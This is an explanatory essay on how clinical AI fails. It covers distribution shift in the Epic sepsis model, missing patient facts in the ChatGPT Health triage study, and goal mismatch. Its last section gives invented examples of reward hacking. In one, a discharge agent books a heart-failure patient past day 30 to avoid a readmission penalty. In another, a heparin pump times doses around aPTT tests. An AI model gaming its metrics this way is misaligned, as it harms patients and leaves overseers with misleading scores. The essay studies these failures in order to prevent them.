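Some models depend on the scanner even though nobody intended them to. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC was only 0.52 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on scanner type, order priority, and patient characteristics such as age and sex. The model had mostly learned which patients get which scans, and this differs between hospitals.

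### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

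Epic replied in a statement to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that a higher threshold would reduce false positives. That is true, but the model would then miss more patients, and the AUC already accounts for every possible threshold.

It isn't clear how much of the poor result was due to shift. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, so Epic and the researchers were partly measuring different things. A later comparison of hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, gave better evidence of shift. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

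*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

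Xu and colleagues cite this rise as an example of a model losing accuracy over time, but the study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. Cancellations alone would not have increased the total number of alerts, so the new patients must have triggered many, but some of those alerts may have been correct. The study is good evidence that a change in the patient population can overload staff within weeks, but it doesn't establish that the model became less accurate.

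Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the new version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It beat the first version in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

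| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even after local training, the same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, but a larger share of its alerts were true than at Michigan, because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. Adjusting for prevalence alone gives the exact share of true alerts only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often differ between hospitals.

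These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Why a model stays confident

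Many models' confidence scores don't fall when the input is unlike the training data, because the scores measure how strongly the input points to one answer, not how familiar the input is.

Suppose a simple model estimates the risk of infection from heart rate alone, and that it learned from adults with rates between 60 and 120 beats per minute. With invented figures, its formula is:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (heart rate − 110)))

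The formula gives 12% at 90 beats per minute and 73% at 120. A healthy newborn's heart can beat 150 times a minute, for which the formula gives 98%. The model's confidence is highest for the newborn, even though its training data contained no newborns, because 150 is far above 110 and the formula doesn't account for which patients were in the training data.

If a model chooses from a fixed list of diseases, its probabilities for them must add up to 100%, even when the patient's disease isn't on the list.

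Generative models of health records produce a different kind of misleading number. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) explains that such a model may simulate 100 possible futures for a patient and report a 60% risk of readmission if the patient returns to hospital in 60 of them. That 60% is the share of simulations that ended in readmission, and clinicians can rely on it as an estimate of real risk only if somebody has checked the model's calibration.

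Language models also write explanations, but these don't help much in spotting errors. In *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* (2024), all but one of the models consistently gave a logical justification for the diagnosis they chose. Some of those diagnoses were wrong, so a reader could not identify the errors by checking whether the model had given a sensible explanation.

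### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models answer a familiar kind of question when it changes slightly. They replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

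All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that really reasoned would have kept its score.

This claim seems too strong. A model only needs to find the most plausible option to answer the original question, but it must be sure enough to reject every option to answer the altered one, which is harder even for someone who understands the medicine. The study also didn't test people, who might lose marks too. But an agent does have to reject every option when the patient has something that isn't on its list.

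The two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Newer models of this kind may well lose less still.

### Abstention and escalation

The usual protection is to let the agent decline to decide. It works like this:

1. The model produces an answer and a confidence score, such as 85%.
2. The developers compare past scores with what happened to patients and adjust them, so that about 85% of the answers with a score of 85% are right.
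3. The hospital sets a threshold.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent acts. If not, it abstains and escalates the case, giving the clinician the findings and the reason it stopped.

The threshold trades errors against work. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| Threshold | Cases referred to a clinician | Errors in the cases the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
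| 80% | 150 | 35 |
| 95% | 400 | 10 |

The first 150 referrals prevent 45 of the agent's errors, about one for every three referrals. The next 250 prevent 25, or one for every ten. At five minutes each, the 400 referrals take a clinician about 33 hours.

When the agent should stop and refer a case to a clinician depends on how bad an error would be. If an error is as bad as 20 referrals, and *p* is the probability that the agent is right, referring is better when (1 − *p*) × 20 > 1, that is, when *p* is below 95%. This assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician would get 3% of such cases wrong, the threshold drops to 92%.

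All of this relies on the confidence score, which distribution shift can make unreliable. The newborn's 98% score would pass either threshold. A safer agent therefore also checks whether the case resembles those it was trained on, whatever the score. Challen and colleagues recommend that a system refuse to predict when it detects input unlike its training data.

The simplest such check is a rule that rejects any patient whose age or measurements fall outside the range in the training data. Another is to train several models and see whether they agree. De Fauw and colleagues had five networks label each scan, and the networks produced five very different maps for scans from the unfamiliar scanner. A hospital could have used that disagreement to stop the system before it made a referral. But agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.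 For example, five versions of the heart-rate formula would probably all mistakenly give the newborn a high risk of infection.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend confidence thresholds and call for tests of how agents escalate cases and how they perform under distribution shift. Tests need to cover escalation under shift, because an agent that escalates sensibly on familiar cases may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

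### States that the agent creates

An agent's own actions can also lead it into situations unlike its training data, even if the hospital and its patients stay the same.

Van Calster and colleagues describe how using a model can make its risk predictions too high. If the model identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them successfully, fewer of them fall ill than the model predicts, because it learned from similar patients who did not get the extra treatment.

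An agent that chooses the treatment can go further. Suppose the heparin pump learned from the records of doctors who rarely raised the rate three times in a row, because they stopped to look for another explanation after the second increase. If the pump raises the rate a third time, the patient is in a state that the records hardly cover. Its next estimate is then a guess, and a bad guess can take the patient further from anything in the data. (Such errors can compound over a long chain of actions.)

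The agent's actions can also change what the record means. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. In ordinary hospital records, an antibiotic prescription often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. If an agent prescribed antibiotics because the sepsis score was high, the prescription could raise the next score without any new evidence. Similarly, when a doctor doesn't order a test, that often suggests the patient looked well, but an agent may simply not have asked for the test.

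More records of ordinary care would not fix this, because doctors don't make the same choices as the agent. Developers need data on what happens after the agent acts, which they can collect in simulation or under close supervision.

### Clinicians and newer models

Clinicians also meet unfamiliar cases and often get them wrong. On one hard case in *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, only 6% of 3,624 human respondents chose the right diagnosis. Since people can't handle every unfamiliar case, it would be unfair to demand that an agent do so.

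Challen and colleagues say that clinicians tend to notice when they are out of their depth, and then slow down or ask a colleague. This is the argument for treating agents differently, but they don't measure this tendency, and some doctors are surely overconfident. The scanner study doesn't settle the question either. Specialists made errors in only 1.7% to 3.4% of cases on the second scanner, but they had the patients' notes, and their hospital used the machine routinely.

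A stronger reason is that every copy of a model makes the same mistake, whereas doctors, who have different training, make different ones. If hundreds of hospitals use a model that misreads a new laboratory test, they may all have the problem in the same week.

The other objection is that current language models are trained on so much text that little is new to them. This is partly true. A language model would almost certainly identify 150 beats per minute as normal for a newborn. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams, so their knowledge transfers well to another country and language.

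Training on a wide range of text helps most when the patients change, because somebody has usually written about the new patients. It helps less with the other two forms of shift, because textbooks don't record how many patients on a particular ward have sepsis this month or whether the laboratory has just changed its test. The agent can retrieve such facts only if the hospital has measured them and made them available to it. For kidney-injury models, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026) concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more than a complex design when a model moves to a new hospital.

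## Missing facts about the patient

A model can contain the right medical knowledge, be used on the kind of patient it was trained on, and still make a bad decision because it lacks one fact. The heparin pump, for example, raised the rate for a man who had just fallen and hit his head, without any information about the fall.

### Four ways to miss a fact

The fall could have escaped the pump in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

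| What went wrong | With the fall, for example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the fact | The patient fell while alone and told no one | Someone has to observe or measure it, or the system has to be safe without it |
| The fact was out of reach | A nurse wrote a note, but the pump reads only laboratory values | Connecting the pump to the notes |
| The system did not ask | The pump could have sent the nurse a question but did not | Making it ask, and wait for the answer |
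| The system had the fact and did not use it | The pump received the note and raised the rate anyway | Retraining the model, or adding a rule that stops it |

To find out which of these happened, investigators can check the system's input first. If the note about the fall is there, the pump received the information but didn't use it. If the note is elsewhere in the hospital's records, the pump couldn't access it. If there is no note, investigators can then find out whether the patient or a nurse knew about the fall and whether the pump had any way to get that information from them.

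More than one remedy may work. If the pump can't read the note but can message the nurse, either giving it access to the notes or having it message the nurse to check would prevent the error.

A system can lack a fact even when it has a lot of data. For example, a pharmacy's dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected, but the diagnosis and the latest kidney test may be only in the full health record. Connecting the full record, though, puts the one line about the fall among thousands of others, so the pump is more likely to have the fact and not use it.

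### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

One program in the project produced readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

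Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the project's datasets, which has 46 inputs for each of its 14,199 patients. The inputs include age, heart rate, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings, but not intensive care. The researchers' own model learned the same thing about asthma.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 25% would die if sent home and 6% would die in intensive care, where nearly all of them go. The model then learns a risk of about 6% for patients with asthma. That is the right value for P(death | asthma) under the usual care, but the decision to send someone home depends on P(death | asthma, sent home), which is 25%.

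Adding intensive care to the inputs would help only if some patients with asthma had not received it. If all of them did, no record shows what happens to such a patient at home, and more records from hospitals that follow the same practice wouldn't either. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data.

(By the test in the first section, the model has a knowledge gap, since its training data misrepresent how dangerous asthma is. The cause of that gap is a fact missing from the record of each past patient.)

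An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma rule made the model's predictions more accurate. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight, had an AUC of 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got intensive treatment, a network might wrongly predict that pregnancy lowers a patient's risk. With logistic regression, the researchers could correct the asthma rule by changing one weight.

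Caruana and colleagues' model shows a separate graph for each input, and a doctor can delete or redraw any that look wrong. Besides asthma, the model associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is again the reason. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than those of the less readable methods they compared it with, so readability did not reduce accuracy on these data.

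A current language model would probably not claim that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because the medical literature describes the danger. A model trained mainly on hospital records could still make this kind of mistake, especially about a treatment pattern that nobody has written about.

### Insulin pumps and meals

Automated insulin delivery is already in routine use, but the systems still rely on the user for important information about meals. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's insulin delivery every 5 to 10 minutes to keep glucose within a target range. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, lists six that are approved and in clinical use. All six are "hybrid", which means that the user has to enter meals.

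Hybrid insulin delivery systems rely on users to report meals because the sensor measures glucose, not food. When glucose starts to rise, the body is already absorbing the meal, and the insulin that the pump then delivers takes time to work. Exercise causes the opposite problem because it can lower glucose after the pump has delivered insulin, which it can't take back. Some systems have settings for exercise and illness, but the user has to switch them on. Better training would not give the algorithm the information that someone is about to eat, and users sometimes forget to enter it.

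*Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* studied 18 adults with type 1 diabetes who ate a standard meal without taking their usual dose of insulin for it. An automated system delivered standard insulin on one occasion and a faster kind on the other. The analysis included 17 of the participants. Over eight hours, their glucose was in the target range of 3.9 to 10 mmol/L for 39.9% of the time with standard insulin and 49.3% with the faster insulin, a difference that was not statistically significant. Glucose was above the range for most of the remaining time. Low glucose, which is more dangerous in the short term, was rare with both insulins.

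Other trials removed meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes the Pancreas4ALL study, in which 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days in each of three modes: entering the carbohydrates in each meal, announcing the meal without an amount, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes. These results are encouraging, but the study was too small to detect a moderate difference. The figures can't be compared directly with the 40% to 49% above, which covers only the hours around one unannounced meal.

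Comparing such a system with the treatment patients would otherwise get is a better way to judge whether it is useful. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis. They used CamAPS HX, an automated system that needs no meal announcements, for 20 days and conventional insulin treatment for another 20. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the automated system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose when using the automated system.

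So a system can lack an important fact and still do better than the alternative. But CamAPS HX gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can correct a bad dose before it does much harm. An agent that renews a prescription for three months may get no sign of a mistake until the patient is ill.

### When the patient doesn't know what to mention

Decision theory gives a way to work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose the heparin pump can ask a nurse whether the patient has recently fallen, and that 4% of patients have. For those patients, raising the rate scores −23 and leaving it alone scores 0. If the pump asks first, it avoids a loss of 23 points in 4% of cases, so asking is worth

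0.04 × 23 = 0.92 points per patient

Raising the rate for everyone scores 4.5 points on average. Asking first increases the average to 5.42, minus a penalty for interrupting the nurse, so the pump should ask if that penalty is less than 0.92 points. Asking is useful only if an answer could change the dose.

Doctors learn which questions are worth asking. A chatbot that relies on patients to volunteer the important facts will often miss some, because patients mostly don't know which facts matter.

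*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured how much performance drops when a person relays the facts to the model. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the public to read medical scenarios, name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

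| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group.

In the NPR report *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Andrew Bean gives the example of two people who described the same emergency to a model. One wrote that it was "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model sent them to the emergency room. The other left that out, and the model recommended taking aspirin and staying at home. An obvious next step for a doctor would have been to ask how severe the headache was.

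Missing facts explain only part of the gap. Participants left out symptoms, but some also misapplied correct advice. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time, so if better questions had drawn out every relevant fact and everyone had followed the advice, the users' score would have risen by only about 12 percentage points.

OpenAI told NPR that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since fixed some of the problems. Those fixes may well have improved the models' medical judgement, but a better model would still need to ask how bad the headache was if the patient didn't say.

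### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it judged the urgency of medical cases. The team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

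They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had commented on how serious the symptoms were, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, such as a lack of insurance. That made 960 prompts. Three physicians had decided the correct level of urgency using clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and for these the results were:

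| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline result was that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. All 64 concerned either an asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The study also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The study is therefore good evidence of a serious weakness with some emergencies that develop gradually, but 52% is not an estimate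 of how many emergencies the product misses in general.

In most of the asthma errors, ChatGPT Health had the relevant fact but did not use it. One response described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several responses gave the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as the reason for such advice.

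Extra facts sometimes made the advice worse. When given only symptoms, ChatGPT Health referred the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all 16 responses. When the prompt also included blood tests that confirmed the diagnosis, 5 of 16 responses did not refer the patient there, and some of those 5 described the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Across all the vignettes with one correct answer, though, adding test results and other findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%.

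A similar problem affected the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no test results were given, and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. Normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, which covered seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts in two versions each.

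The most misunderstood result is an odds ratio of 11.7 for *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to early information. Some variants included a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", while others contained a false alarm. In the 30 borderline vignettes, where two levels of urgency were both acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment and 8 of 240 without one. These counts give a simple odds ratio of about 4.5. The figure of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for some vignettes being easier to shift than others.

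That figure covers shifts in either direction. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, a comment didn't significantly change how often the advice was not urgent enough. A friend's opinion can influence the system, but the study doesn't show that it makes the system miss emergencies.

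### The dispute over follow-up questions

The study's prompts told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026), the company said the product is meant for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions.

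The researchers replied that their vignettes were clear and complete, so the system was unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real patients give. But a patient who starts with a vague message may end up giving a complete description if the chatbot asks good questions, and the study couldn't measure that. Still, in the asthma vignette with test results, ChatGPT Health already had the patient's carbon dioxide and oxygen levels, and it is hard to see what else it needed to know to send the patient to hospital.

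(The two sides also give different impressions of how many people were at risk. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives a figure of about 40 million daily users for ChatGPT Health, but Riddle gives it for ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health.)

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the baseline variant of each vignette and changed the format of the prompt. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers that were not urgent enough was:

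- 17% with the original prompt;
- 35% with the original wording but without the instructions on how to answer;
- 50% when they rewrote the case in a patient's words and let the model answer freely;
- 21% with the same rewritten case when the model had to answer with one letter.

Every free-form answer that counted as an error in the rewritten cases recommended care one level less urgent than required, and most were plans that depended on the patient's next message. For example, the models told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also acted as the judges, often scored this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe. The physician also disagreed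 that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, but three doctors working from guidelines had concluded that the patient did.

These results weaken the 52% figure considerably, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. Their 17% is also more fairly compared with 25% than with 52%, since ChatGPT Health got one of the four emergencies wrong in the baseline variants.

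The models also could not send a second message. Across all 60 rewritten cases, 37% of the free answers included at least one direct question to the patient, but none of these questions received a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with scripted patient answers, which they consider the most important experiment missing from this research. Until someone runs that test, OpenAI's objection is plausible but unproven.

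Tests suggest that newer models perform better but can still give the wrong advice when they have all the facts. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) put all the facts needed for the right decision in every message. The chatbots still underestimated 23 emergencies, and they reported high confidence each time, so a rule that escalated low-confidence cases to a clinician would have missed them all.

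The order in which the model receives facts may matter too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) studied triage in which the model receives information in stages. It found that language models rely too heavily on the chief complaint, the main reason the patient gives for seeking help, and don't properly account for later evidence. If so, follow-up questions will help less than OpenAI suggests, because the model also has to revise its assessment based on the answers.

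### Adapting to context at the time of use

Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and their colleagues propose a more general remedy. They define contextual errors much as the first section does. Their preprint *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) gives two common causes of these errors: models trained in one setting perform worse in another, and many models learn from general literature, exam questions or narrow tasks that lack the complexity of real care.

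The first of these is distribution shift, which can occur even when the system has every relevant fact about the patient. Records from the new hospital would help with a shift, but an agent would not learn from them that a particular patient has no car.

Li and colleagues want models to adjust their reasoning while in use, without retraining, which they call *context switching*. A model might classify a tumour from microscope images when they are available, and rely on laboratory values and notes when they aren't. An agent might send parts of a case to different components, such as one that extracts the patient's history and one that interprets laboratory results. *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, the version published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, argues that the usual methods of adaptation, such as further training, careful prompts and retrieval, can be hard to extend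 to every specialty and population.

One of their examples shows both the appeal of the idea and its main limit. A patient who never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms. The obvious response is to remind the patient to book an appointment, but that is useless if the patient lives too far from the clinic, has no childcare or can't take time off work.

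A model that adapts well could suggest something better if it had information about the childcare, but hospital records often omit such things. Li and colleagues describe context switching as the flexible use of existing knowledge, so it could help a system use a fact it already has, and perhaps choose which records to search. If nobody recorded why the patient missed the appointment, the agent would also have to ask the patient. Li and colleagues suggest a chatbot that monitors the patient's symptoms at home and shares the conversations with the medical team. This could collect the missing fact, but it doesn't get the patient to the specialist.

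The proposal is also untested. The paper is a perspective without experiments, so it doesn't show that a model can switch contexts reliably or that switching works better than a good prompt with the right records attached. Li and colleagues say that researchers first need new benchmarks with combinations of data the model has not seen before. These are hard to build because test cases are difficult to keep out of the training data of very large models. Li and colleagues also suggest testing systems that talk to patients by measuring how often the patient reaches the right specialist and keeps the appointment.

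## Goals that depart from good care

An agent with mismatched goals can choose a bad action even if it has perfect medical knowledge and every fact about the patient, because its objective rewards that action.

Imagine an agent that plans patients' care after they leave hospital and can foresee the exact result of every plan. The hospital has told it to minimise the number of patients who return within 30 days. One man's heart failure will get worse on day 27. He will recover fully if he comes in that day, but waiting until day 31 will permanently damage his kidneys. Only a return on day 27 would count against the agent, so it books him in for day 31.

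With perfect foresight, P(s | x) in the decision formula is 1 for the patient's true state and 0 for every other state. The sum then reduces to U(s, a), the value the objective gives each action in that state, and nothing in the calculation corrects U if it is wrong. Better knowledge can even make the result worse. The agent could schedule the patient's return around the 30-day limit only because it could predict the date of the relapse.

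### Five forms of goal mismatch

Most objectives contain a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the outcome people care about. Some proxies are poor from the start. For example, the cost of a patient's care indicates little about how ill she is if she can't afford to see a doctor.

Other proxies are a fair guide until a system starts to optimise them. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without achieving the outcome it stands for, as the agent did by delaying the man's return. One way to tell reward hacking from a poor proxy is to ask whether the measure was a good guide before the system could influence it.

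An objective can also leave something out. Challen and colleagues imagine a system that tries to maximise the time a patient on heparin spends in the therapeutic range, and manages the infusion so carefully that other medicines arrive late. The patient's clotting is well controlled, as the measure indicates, but the objective doesn't account for the side effect of delaying other medicines.

The objective may also cover every outcome but weight them wrongly, most often by treating all errors as equal when some do far more harm than others.

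These four forms are mistakes by developers, who could in principle correct them. The remaining form is a disagreement over values. The patient, the clinician, the hospital and the payer may want different things, in which case no single objective is right for all of them.

### The heparin pump and the six-hourly test

Suppose a nurse measures the patient's aPTT every six hours, and the developers reward the pump for each reading in range. If a steady infusion keeps the patient in range for 20 hours a day (an invented figure), an average of 3.3 of the four daily readings will be in range.

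The pump learns by trial and error, and at some point it happens to give a large dose shortly before a test. The dose brings the aPTT into range for about two hours, including the time of the test, and then wears off. If the pump does this before every test, all four readings are in range, but the patient is in range for only about two hours in every six.

| | Steady infusion | Dose before each test |
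|---|---|---|
| Hours in range per day | 20 | 8 |
| Score with 1 point per good reading, tests at fixed times | 3.3 | 4 |
| Score with 1 point per good reading, tests at random times | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Score with 1 point per hour in range | 20 | 8 |

When tests happen at fixed times, the pump scores best by timing its doses around them. Rewarding hours in range removes that advantage, but it requires knowing the aPTT between tests. Challen and colleagues warn that a heparin system may need inconveniently frequent and expensive measurements. Testing at random times is cheaper because it takes the same four tests a day, and it works as long as the pump can't predict the next one.

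Hours in range is also a flawed measure because it treats every hour out of range alike. Suppose one plan keeps the patient in range for 20 hours and leaves the aPTT slightly short for the other four. A more aggressive plan keeps the patient in range for 21 hours, but the aPTT is dangerously long for the other three and the patient could bleed. The pump chooses the aggressive plan. If the developers subtract 1 point for each slightly short hour and 10 for each dangerously long one, the scores change from 20 and 21 to 16 and −9, and the pump chooses the safer plan.

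This objective still covers only clotting. If the patient needs an antibiotic through the same intravenous line, pausing the heparin might lose the pump a point. A pump that controlled the line would then score higher by delaying the antibiotic.

### Errors that do unequal harm

Challen and colleagues discuss a study that compared dermatologists with a machine at recognising skin cancer. Both had difficulty telling harmless moles from melanoma, but the dermatologists were more cautious and diagnosed too many cancers. This lowered their accuracy, so comparing them with the machine on accuracy alone makes them look worse even though their approach was safer.

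The weights given to different errors can change which system scores better. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 moles are melanomas. System A misses 8 of them and raises 12 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98%. System B misses 1 and raises 60 false alarms, so its accuracy is about 94%. Training for accuracy favours A. But if a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 unnecessary biopsies, A's errors are as bad as 412 unnecessary biopsies and B's are as bad as 110.

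B is better whenever a missed melanoma is at least seven times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put the ratio below seven, so the choice doesn't depend on it being exactly 50.

### Health cost as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

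At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This was because unequal access to care meant the health system spent less on Black patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs fairly well and, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, equally well for both groups. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $12,000 next year and the other will cost $8,000 because they can rarely get to a clinic. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, it will leave out the second patient even if both forecasts are perfect, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the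 problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But they describe the product as typical of the industry, and the reasoning applies wherever some patients get less care than they need.

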